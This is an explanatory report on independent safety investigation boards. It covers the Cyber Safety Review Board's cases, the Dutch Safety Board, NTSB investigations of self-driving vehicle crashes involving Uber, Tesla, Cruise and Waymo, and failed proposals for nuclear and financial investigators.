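Log4j is a free component that programmers build into other software to record what that software does. In late 2021 researchers found a flaw in it that let attackers take over a huge number of systems. Many of the systems' owners did not know they were using Log4j. The CSRB reported in July 2022 that the flaw would remain a danger for years. Commentators mostly praised the report, though Herr notes concerns that its recommendations were broad and that the review had started while companies were still dealing with the flaw.

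The second review covered Lapsus$, a gang that broke into large companies with simple tricks. One was SIM swapping, in which an attacker persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to the attacker's phone and then receives the victim's login codes. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, and its chairwoman said the commission was following the board's recommendation.

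That is the clearest case of a regulator acting on the board's advice, but critics wondered why the board had chosen a gang that the industry already knew well. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later joined the board, came to agree with the critics. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), he argues that the board should investigate specific incidents where it can learn something that private researchers cannot.

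### What Microsoft told the board

The third review met that test. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

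The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to approve the digital passes that show a user has logged in. With it, they could make their own passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after an outage, and had not finished an automatic replacement system. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email accept it too.

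The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, because it had paid for a premium service with more detailed logs and had written its own alert to monitor them. The Commerce Department had not bought the service. When it tried to find out what the hackers had done, Microsoft could not supply the detailed records for earlier weeks because it had never collected them.

The board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. It concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies already had safeguards that could have blocked or detected the attack, which made this conclusion hard to dismiss as hindsight. The board made 25 recommendations, including that Microsoft's chief executive publish a plan with deadlines for security reforms and that cloud companies stop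 charging extra for security logs.

The review also made Microsoft correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had published a blog post saying that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft later realized that it had no crash dump containing the key. In November it told the board that the post was inaccurate, but it left the post up unchanged. Lawyers often control what a company discloses about a breach, and when the board asked about plans for a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal "attorney-client privileged information". It corrected the post in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly.

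Voluntary cooperation therefore produced a severe report on Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies. Greene credits the report with prompting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to tell all employees to put security ahead of other priorities. Few government reports get that kind of response, but Greene is not a neutral judge, because he helped create the board and advised its chair during this review.

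Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, though, because it sells a great deal of software to the federal government. A company with no government contracts would have less to lose by refusing, and Greene himself finds it easy to imagine one refusing to provide information or meet the board. The board also relied on briefings and written answers. Microsoft said it had developed 46 hypotheses about the theft and assigned a team to each, but the board could not search the company's systems to check the results.

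When the board finished, nobody had established how the hackers got the key. A subpoena would probably not have changed that, because Microsoft no longer had, or had never kept, the logs that might have shown the theft. The board recommended that cloud companies keep records of all access to such keys for at least two years after a key expires.

### Competitors and colleagues as investigators

The board needed people who understood cloud computing, and many such people worked for companies that sold it. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare that she stepped aside from the Microsoft review. DHS recused four members in all, and 12 took part.

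Recusal dealt with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it deprived the board of some of its experts and could not remove every suspicion. Dmitri Alperovitch, the deputy chair for the review, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. He no longer worked there, and government ethics lawyers had cleared him, but Microsoft could still have used the connection to contest the findings. Industry members of the CSRB also helped write its conclusions, whereas the NTSB relies on industry engineers but keeps them out of the analysis.

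The federal members had a different conflict of interest. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all had seats, and all three had helped respond to the Microsoft intrusion. If one of them had responded badly, its own official would have helped judge that response.

The board's closeness to CISA caused trouble in late 2024, after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The board opened a review while CISA was still helping the victims. Greene, then a senior CISA official, says companies were afraid that CISA would pass what they told it to the board. They were more comfortable talking to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. He spent weeks assuring them that CISA would not share their information with the board, and he now calls the failure to make the board visibly independent "perhaps the biggest mistake" in its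 design.

This is useful evidence because Greene was criticizing his own work. It also shows that poor separation can do harm before an investigator publishes anything, since victims worried about a later report may tell emergency responders less.

### Dismissal by memo

On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the CSRB. DHS's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). It made no specific accusation against the board. A former member of two other DHS committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the department would now get committees that told it what it wanted to hear.

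The Salt Typhoon review stopped, and accounts differ on how far it had got. Cybersecurity Dive described the board as "deep into" the investigation, but a dismissed member, who is the better source, told Axios that it was in the early stages (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, thought any successors would probably have to start again.

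Troy Edgar, Trump's nominee for deputy homeland security secretary, supported the dismissals but told senators that the board would return "at the right time". MeriTalk's *DHS Nominee Says Cyber Safety Review Board Will Be Reconstituted* reports his remarks. Four Democratic senators later pressed the department to hurry. By September 2025 the administration had kept Biden's order in force but had appointed nobody. In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

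The CSRB had no statute of its own, so a single memo stopped its work, whereas English ministers needed an Act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB, and they failed. Alperovitch has since said that a new board should be independent and have full-time members.

### A Dutch board for almost everything

The Dutch Safety Board opened in February 2005. The Netherlands already had an investigator for transport accidents, but two disasters had shown its limits. A fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in May 2000, killing 23 people, and a café fire in Volendam killed 14 on the following New Year's night. The government had to set up a temporary commission for each.

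Parliament gave a single permanent board a general mandate. The board may investigate almost any event that killed or injured people or damaged property or the environment, or could have done so. Its investigators can enter premises, take evidence and require people to answer questions. The law restricts the use of the board's material in court, and ministers must respond to recommendations addressed to them.

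The board first used this mandate for computer security in 2012, when it reported on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011, a hacker had broken into the company's systems and created false certificates. The investigation needed no new law, and the board finished it a decade before the CSRB's first report.

Its larger study concerned Citrix, an American company whose software lets employees reach their office network from home. On December 17, 2019, Citrix revealed a serious flaw in the software and offered a temporary fix. Hackers attacked many organizations that had not yet applied the fix, according to HSD Foundation's *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety* (2021).

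The Dutch government's cybersecurity center mainly served central government and critical services, and had little authority to warn anyone else. Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) warned some of the others by scanning the internet for vulnerable servers and contacting their owners. The Dutch Safety Board stressed the volunteers' importance, as one of them, van 't Hof, noted in *DIVD in report Dutch Safety Board* (2021). The board's report also discussed the SolarWinds attack, which the CSRB never reviewed.

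The Dutch Safety Board asked software makers to cooperate on safer ways of writing software, and to warn and help all their customers quickly when they found a flaw. It wanted the government to make sure every potential victim was warned. *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* also called for one official to be accountable for digital security across government, with the power to intervene, much as a finance ministry oversees public spending. It recommended making larger companies legally accountable for their own security.

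It is hard to tell how much difference this made. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires software makers to fix flaws and tell users about them, but many people besides the Dutch board had wanted such a law. In July 2025 another Citrix flaw forced the Dutch prosecution service to take its systems largely offline. The cybersecurity center had issued warnings in June and early July, and the justice ministry said it had installed the recommended patches, but these did not fully remove the flaw (DutchNews.nl (2025)). Better warnings could not have solved that problem, because only Citrix could have supplied a better patch.

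### Does a general mandate remove the delay?

A general mandate removes the wait for a new law, which lasted decades in most of the industries described so far, but it does not make an investigation fast. The Dutch board, which has stronger powers than the CSRB, published its Citrix report two years after the company revealed the flaw. The CSRB finished its Microsoft review about seven months after receiving the assignment, though the cases differ and the Dutch study was broader.

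Countries without a general investigator would have to pass a law to create one, so a general mandate would save them time only on technologies that come after AI, unless they extended the remit of a body they already had. They would also have to define the mandate's scope carefully. A law written around death, injury and damage clearly covers a robot that hurts someone, but lawyers could argue for a long time over whether it covers an AI agent that copied confidential files and harmed nobody.

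Expertise is a more serious difficulty, because a board that investigates trains, hospitals and software cannot keep specialists in all of them. It can hire outside experts, as the NTSB does for unusual problems, and some questions require few specialists. An experienced investigator can find out who knew about the Citrix flaw, whom they warned and when, without being able to write the software. But finding out why Citrix's engineers made the error, and why their tests missed it, requires people who can read the code and a company willing to show it to them.

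That company may also be abroad. Dutch investigators have the power to enter an office in Amsterdam but not one in Florida, where Citrix had its headquarters. Under Annex 13, the country where an airplane was designed takes part in the investigation of a crash, and its investigators can obtain records from the manufacturer. No comparable agreement exists for software. The Dutch board asked the software industry to respond to its recommendations. One reply, from the trade association BSA (2022), supported the aim of better security but pointed out that Citrix had not been a member during the incidents or the investigation.

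The best argument for a multi-sector board may be that it is easier to sustain. Major computer incidents are irregular, and Greene found that a government office cannot easily keep a skilled team idle between them. Investigators on a general board can work on other accidents, such as derailments, in the meantime. A general board also has supporters in many sectors and depends less on any one sector, whereas the CSB has had to look for allies among the chemical companies it investigates.

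The disadvantage is that AI incidents would compete with other accidents for the board's attention. EU law requires member states to investigate serious air, rail and sea accidents, so the Dutch board cannot postpone those cases for a software failure that it has no duty to investigate.

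## Road vehicles and self-driving cars: the first AI systems to face independent investigators

The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it can choose which road crashes to investigate, and it chooses very few. Yet the NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, compared with fewer than 400 in civil aviation. Because it can choose, the board was also able to investigate self-driving vehicles as soon as they began carrying passengers, without waiting for a new law.

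### Why most crashes go to the police

Police investigate a road crash mainly to find out whether a driver broke the law, and insurers want to know who should pay. In 2018 about 100 people died on the roads each day, usually one or two at a time and often for familiar reasons such as speed or alcohol. A full safety investigation of each death would need thousands of investigators, and most of their findings would already be well known.

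This leaves gaps, because police looking for a guilty driver have little reason to examine other causes. In July 2023 a Greyhound coach in Illinois hit three trucks parked on the shoulder of an exit ramp, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that the coach driver was fatigued, but it also criticized Greyhound for not dealing with his repeated unsafe driving and pointed to a shortage of truck parking.

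The board sent investigators to only 16 highway crashes in 2025. It picks crashes that kill many people, raise a national safety issue or involve new technology. Investigating self-driving cars is a good use of its time because a software error may be present in every car that runs the same version, so one investigation can reveal a fault in a whole fleet.

Americans had been buying cars for about 70 years before the NTSB opened in 1967, but the board already existed when self-driving vehicles arrived. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, its first case involving one was the collision of a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas in November 2017, on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers.

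### Tempe: six seconds of software decisions

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

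| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane, or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
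| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time for the car to stop. Even within Uber's braking limits, it could have stopped from 44 mph in less than four seconds. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it never identified her steady path across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that unknown objects would stay still. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

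Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but did not alert her. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

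The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a system that performed much worse would still have given her a better chance of surviving.

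### What Uber's records showed

The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, so an investigator who had only the interview would have blamed the tablet. But police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show for the whole trip, and the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the time it was moving.

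Uber was a party to the investigation and supplied a large dataset and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Investigators could check the car's speed and movement against Volvo's recorders, but only Uber's system recorded how the software had classified Herzberg, so they could not verify that independently.

The board also found that Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works correctly.

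The board nevertheless put the operator first in its statement of probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so the order is defensible, but it made the company's decisions look secondary. Prosecutors put even more of the responsibility on the operator. They decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

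The board made six recommendations, all about institutions. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test, to require each application to include a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same. The remaining two recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which invited but did not require companies to publish safety assessments of their self-driving systems. The board wanted NHTSA to require the assessments and evaluate them.

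By the time the report came out in November 2019, Uber had put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. The board asked the regulator, NHTSA, for an answer within 90 days (NTSB (2019)). NHTSA (2020) replied in time but kept the assessments voluntary. In June 2021, however, it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

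### Tesla speaks first

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation, and its representative signed an agreement not to release information about the crash. On March 30 Tesla published a blog post blaming driver error, according to Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe*.

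The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on April 6 to explain the rules, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Within days the company issued another statement about the cause. Sumwalt revoked its party status on April 11 and confirmed this the next day in a letter, objecting that the statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause (NTSB, 2018).

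Tesla said instead that it had withdrawn from the agreement, though Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, described this as a move to preempt Tesla's removal. The company also accused the board of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" and dismissed it as an advisory board (Fortune, 2018).

The rule against speaking first matters most when only one side has the data. Tesla could read the car's logs and choose which facts to publish, and Huang could not reply. The board's final report in February 2020 found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier. Tesla's early account was partly right, but it left out Autopilot's steering.

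After Tesla lost party status, the board said it still expected the company to answer requests for data, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018), and it could have subpoenaed the data. Tesla remained a party to two other investigations. The board had much less influence over whether Tesla followed its recommendations. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, it recommended that carmakers stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads they were not designed for. By February 2020, Tesla had still not formally replied.

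### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

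Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the company had meant to rely on the video to show regulators what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging to officials who might have missed it.

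The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The fines came the following year:

| Authority | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Crash reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | A false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

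These fines were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned that November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The NTSB's list of automated-driving investigations does not include the Cruise crash. A board that selects its cases will sometimes pass over an important one. If the board had taken this case, it could have demanded the full recording instead of watching it on a video call, and a party agreement would have forbidden Cruise to hold anything back. The most detailed public account of what Cruise told regulators came from lawyers working for Cruise. They were quite critical of the company, but it had chosen them and decided to publish their findings.

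### Waymo and the school buses

The board's next two self-driving cases involve Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

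Nobody was hurt, so the police and insurers would normally have had little to investigate. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Austin's schools recorded thousands of such violations in the 2025–26 school year, and officials told reporters that human drivers committed the vast majority (School Bus Fleet). Investigating the Waymo vehicle is still useful because Waymo can correct its whole fleet, whereas correcting one human driver doesn't change how others drive. To make that correction, someone must first work out whether the fault is in the software, the question it sends to people, or the training of the people who answer.

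NHTSA had been investigating the problem since October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December to update their software, but the recall does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. A software update alone could not have prevented a wrong answer from Michigan, which is one reason to want a broader investigation than a recall requires.

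The second case is a collision on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that the child reported minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, handling disclosure much better than Cruise had.

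In both cases, investigators also had evidence from sources other than Waymo. The Austin bus had cameras to catch passing drivers, and a school security camera recorded the events in Santa Monica. Video can show what a car did but not why, and Waymo is the only party to either investigation that understands the software. In Tempe, the board could at least compare what Volvo's engineers said with what Uber's said.

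Neither investigation had produced a final report by September 2026. Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, expected the Austin report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The Tempe report took 20 months. A wait that long is reasonable for an aircraft that will fly for decades, but a self-driving company may have replaced its software several times by then. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software six months newer, the car braked in time. The board could issue an urgent recommendation sooner if it finds something that could hurt a child.

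### Britain legislates in advance

Britain has tried to have investigators ready before self-driving cars become common. The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, provides for the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles the government has authorized as self-driving. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, and the Act rules out establishing blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information.

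The Act also addresses what went wrong with Cruise by making it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it was required to provide. A senior manager can also be personally liable.

By early 2026 the government had not announced that any inspectors were in place. It aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 but wanted companies to start small passenger trials from spring 2026, so the cars may well be carrying passengers before there are inspectors to investigate a crash. If a trial car hit someone before then, the police would probably lead the investigation, with the company explaining its own software.

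Britain still has no equivalent of its air, rail and marine branches for ordinary road crashes, which kill about 1,600 people a year. In 2022 the government promised a road safety investigation branch that would study the causes of crashes without assigning blame, but it never introduced the transport bill that was supposed to create it. A new government revived the idea in its road safety strategy of January 2026. The new branch would mainly look for patterns in crash data instead of sending a team to individual crashes, which makes sense when there are so many. Unless Parliament gives it the power to demand information, it will depend on what the police, hospitals and carmakers agree to share.

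## Why nuclear power and finance have no such body, and how the sectors compare

Self-driving cars came under an independent investigator immediately because the NTSB already covered roads. No existing board covered commercial nuclear power or finance, and the United States has never created one for either. Members of Congress proposed a nuclear board at least six times between 1979 and 1992, and the Senate once passed a weak version. Economists proposed one for finance after the 2008 financial crisis.

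### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. Nobody died, and the public received very little radiation.

Almost the same accident as Three Mile Island had begun at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and at Davis-Besse in Ohio in September 1977. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not hear about Beznau until after Three Mile Island. It looked into Davis-Besse, but not thoroughly, and never passed the lessons to the company that ran Three Mile Island. Callan (1998) told the commissioners this history in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities*. In 1975 the NRC had broken up an office that studied reports from working reactors,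 and in 1978 Congress's auditor, the GAO, warned that the NRC had no systematic way of learning from them. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which compared eight investigations, the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but had thought most of them unimportant.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission two weeks after the accident, under the mathematician John Kemeny, with six months to report. The commission could not compel testimony until Carter signed a resolution granting that power on May 23, nearly a quarter of the way through its work, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Commission Operations and Methodology*. It still finished by October 30, faster than the NTSB usually completes a major crash investigation.

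The Kemeny Commission's *Commission Recommendations* called for a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, a committee of up to 15 people to monitor both the agency and the industry, and a search by the agency for patterns in abnormal events. It did not propose a separate accident investigator, but the NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, did. Rogovin's board would have had a wider role than the NTSB, since it would also have checked the NRC's licensing work and heard complaints from the agency's dissenting staff.

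The idea predated the accident. In November 1977 Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested to Representative Morris Udall a board like the NTSB that would study small nuclear events for signs of worse ones to come. The NRC advised against it. The Davis-Besse event, which had happened two months before Lewis's suggestion, would have been an obvious first case.

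### An office inside the regulator and an institute inside the industry

In July 1979 the NRC's commissioners approved a new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD). Its staff did not license or inspect reactors, but they reported to the NRC's top manager. They mostly looked for long-term patterns, while the licensing, inspection and enforcement staff still did most of the investigating immediately after an event.

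The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. By the mid-1980s it was screening about 10,000 reports a year and sending its members 80 to 100 short accounts of significant events, plus 10 to 15 longer ones with recommendations. It also sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member's plant. The companies had good reason to police one another because they feared that a second serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

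INPO resembles the boiler owners' association in Victorian Manchester more than it resembles the NTSB. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, whereas the Manchester association never enrolled every boiler owner. But INPO gives its plant evaluations to the operating company's managers and does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were too lenient.

### The Brookhaven study

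In 1984 Congress told the NRC to study whether it needed an independent investigator, and the NRC hired Brookhaven National Laboratory to do the work. For *An Independent Safety Organization*, Kato, Weinstock and colleagues (1985) interviewed more than 40 people from the nuclear and aviation industries, their regulators and public groups, and reviewed how the NRC had investigated six events.

They found no sign of bias in those investigations but found other faults. In February 1983, breakers that should have shut down a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, failed twice within a few days. The NRC, INPO, the power company and the manufacturer each investigated and interfered with one another's work, and nobody seems to have established the ultimate cause. Officials were slow to see the importance of a reactor coolant leak at the Hatch plant in Georgia. NRC investigators also looked for violations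 to punish while trying to find out what had happened, so plant staff treated them as opponents.

Kato and colleagues admired the NTSB but doubted that nuclear power needed an exact copy. Their main argument was that the FAA runs air traffic control and so may help cause a crash, while the NRC has no operating role at nuclear plants. But regulators can contribute to accidents without operating anything, which weakens this argument. The NRC contributed to Three Mile Island by failing to pass on a warning, and Britain's rail inspectors contributed to the Ladbroke Grove crash.

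Some of the practical differences were more persuasive. An investigator can leave a wrecked airplane untouched, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so staff may have to repair the equipment that failed before anyone can examine it. Replacement electricity for a large plant could cost more than $1 million a day, which added to the pressure to restart. Airplane crashes are also obvious, whereas the NRC usually relied on the power company to notice an event at a plant and recognize its importance.

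Kato and colleagues also expected a small workload, with 8 to 12 events a year needing a full investigation, and thought a separate board would employ fewer than 125 people. They worried that such a small agency would offer poor careers, struggle to hire experts and suffer badly in budget cuts. Their worry about budgets, at least, has since proved justified at the CSB, which has fewer than 50 staff and has faced six proposals to close it.

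As a compromise, they recommended an office of about 80 people inside the NRC, reporting directly to the commissioners. It would run a single investigation of each serious event with the industry's help, as the NTSB does, and publish recommendations that the NRC would have to answer. A separate board could come later if the work grew, much as the NTSB had started inside the Department of Transportation.

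The commissioners rejected even that. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant had another serious event, losing all the water that fed its steam generators, and the NRC tried sending a temporary team of its own staff to investigate. The commissioners adopted this method in October. The teams were supposed to exclude people who had licensed or inspected the plant under investigation.

The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had endorsed the Brookhaven plan and were annoyed. The staff claimed that the new method followed the committee's recommendations, but the committee flatly denied this in *ACRS Comments on the NRC Incident Investigation Program* (1985). The committee thought the Davis-Besse team had done well, but afterward the NRC had divided 41 follow-up tasks among its offices, with no evident plan to combine the results and check the team's preliminary view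 of the cause. The committee asked whether the agency would return to its "balkanized format" as soon as a team disbanded.

### The bills

Representative Mickey Edwards introduced the first bill for a nuclear board in November 1979, and Udall added it to a larger bill two months later. A House committee removed the board's power to oversee the NRC, leaving it only the power to investigate events and make recommendations, but Congress did not pass that version either. A later bill, *H. R. 4648* (U.S. Congress, 1986), proposed a three-person board.

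The best chance for a separate nuclear accident board came in 1988. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the NRC (1988) said it could accept one if Congress also gave the agency a single head, but most commissioners wanted the board inside the agency. They argued that the regulator would still have to investigate accidents and decide how to respond, because it could not rely completely on a separate board for its own safety decisions. They also thought a second agency would blur responsibility for safety. A separate board would duplicate some of the regulator's work, but the FAA and the NTSB overlap this way in aviation. The FAA can ground an airplane within hours of a crash and leave the NTSB to spend a year on the cause.

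That August the Senate voted 89 to 6 to replace the NRC with a new agency with a board under its direction (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 719*, 1988). Congress's auditors generally supported the plan (GAO, *Proposal To Reorganize NRC*, 1988). The White House threatened to oppose it over executive confidentiality and budget-office review of the new agency's rules, but did not mention the board (Reagan, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 1988). The plan never became law, and five commissioners still run the NRC.

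The U.S. Congress' *S. 589* (1989) again proposed a fully independent board. Senator Joe Biden tried once more with an amendment to an energy bill, but the Senate defeated it 63 to 35 on February 19, 1992, according to *Nuclear Safety* (1992), the environmental group LCV's record of the vote.

Congress did create a nuclear safety board in 1988, to oversee the government's nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department ran those plants without an outside regulator, so the lack of independent oversight was hard to dispute. For commercial reactors, the NRC could point to its own investigation teams, and Callan confirms that it did so when Congress kept asking. There had also been no mass deaths to create pressure to pass the proposals, and several of them depended on a wider reorganization of the NRC that was itself disputed.

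The NRC abolished AEOD in March 1999 and divided its work among other offices, expecting to save about ten full-time positions the next year. It kept the investigation teams. Callan had argued that INPO and better internal reviews made a separate office of that size less necessary than it had been in 1979.

Three years later, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. NRC staff had suspected cracking and considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspection, but had let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision. An inspector general can therefore do some of an independent investigator's work, but mostly after something has gone wrong inside the agency, and has little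 to tell other power companies.

### Finance: one commission, three explanations

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to explain the 2008 financial crisis. Democratic leaders chose six of its members and Republican leaders chose four. It could issue subpoenas and interviewed more than 700 people. Congress also told it to refer possible crimes to the Justice Department, so it was not a no-blame inquiry.

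The commission reported in January 2011 and then closed. Its six Democratic appointees blamed weak regulation, reckless companies and too much borrowing, and said that the crisis had been avoidable. Three of the four Republican appointees dissented, giving more weight to a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed the government's housing policy. Congress had already passed its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, six months before the report.

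Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, suggested a permanent investigator to Congress in 2008. Fielding, Lo and Yang made the full case for using the NTSB as a model in *The National Transportation Safety Board* (2010), which the *Journal of Investment Management* published the next year. They argued that the agency had been "remarkably effective" at reducing deaths when regulators and industry followed its advice, and they stressed that it has no regulatory power of its own. Fuller's short account of the proposal, *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB*, adds that an investigator's reports help to "guard the guardians", meaning the regulators.

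Confidentiality is a serious obstacle to an independent investigator in finance. The NTSB publishes its evidence months before its conclusions, and airlines survive the embarrassment. Publishing evidence that a bank is weak could make it fail, because depositors who read it can withdraw their money. US rules therefore keep examiners' findings about a bank secret. Trading firms would also object to showing their positions to an investigator who might publish them.

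This obstacle is smaller once a bank has failed. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published its own review, along with confidential letters its examiners had sent to the bank. In the review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers but also said its own supervisors had been too slow to act. A regulator can therefore criticize itself in public, but Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, and some of the criticism was of his predecessor's policies.

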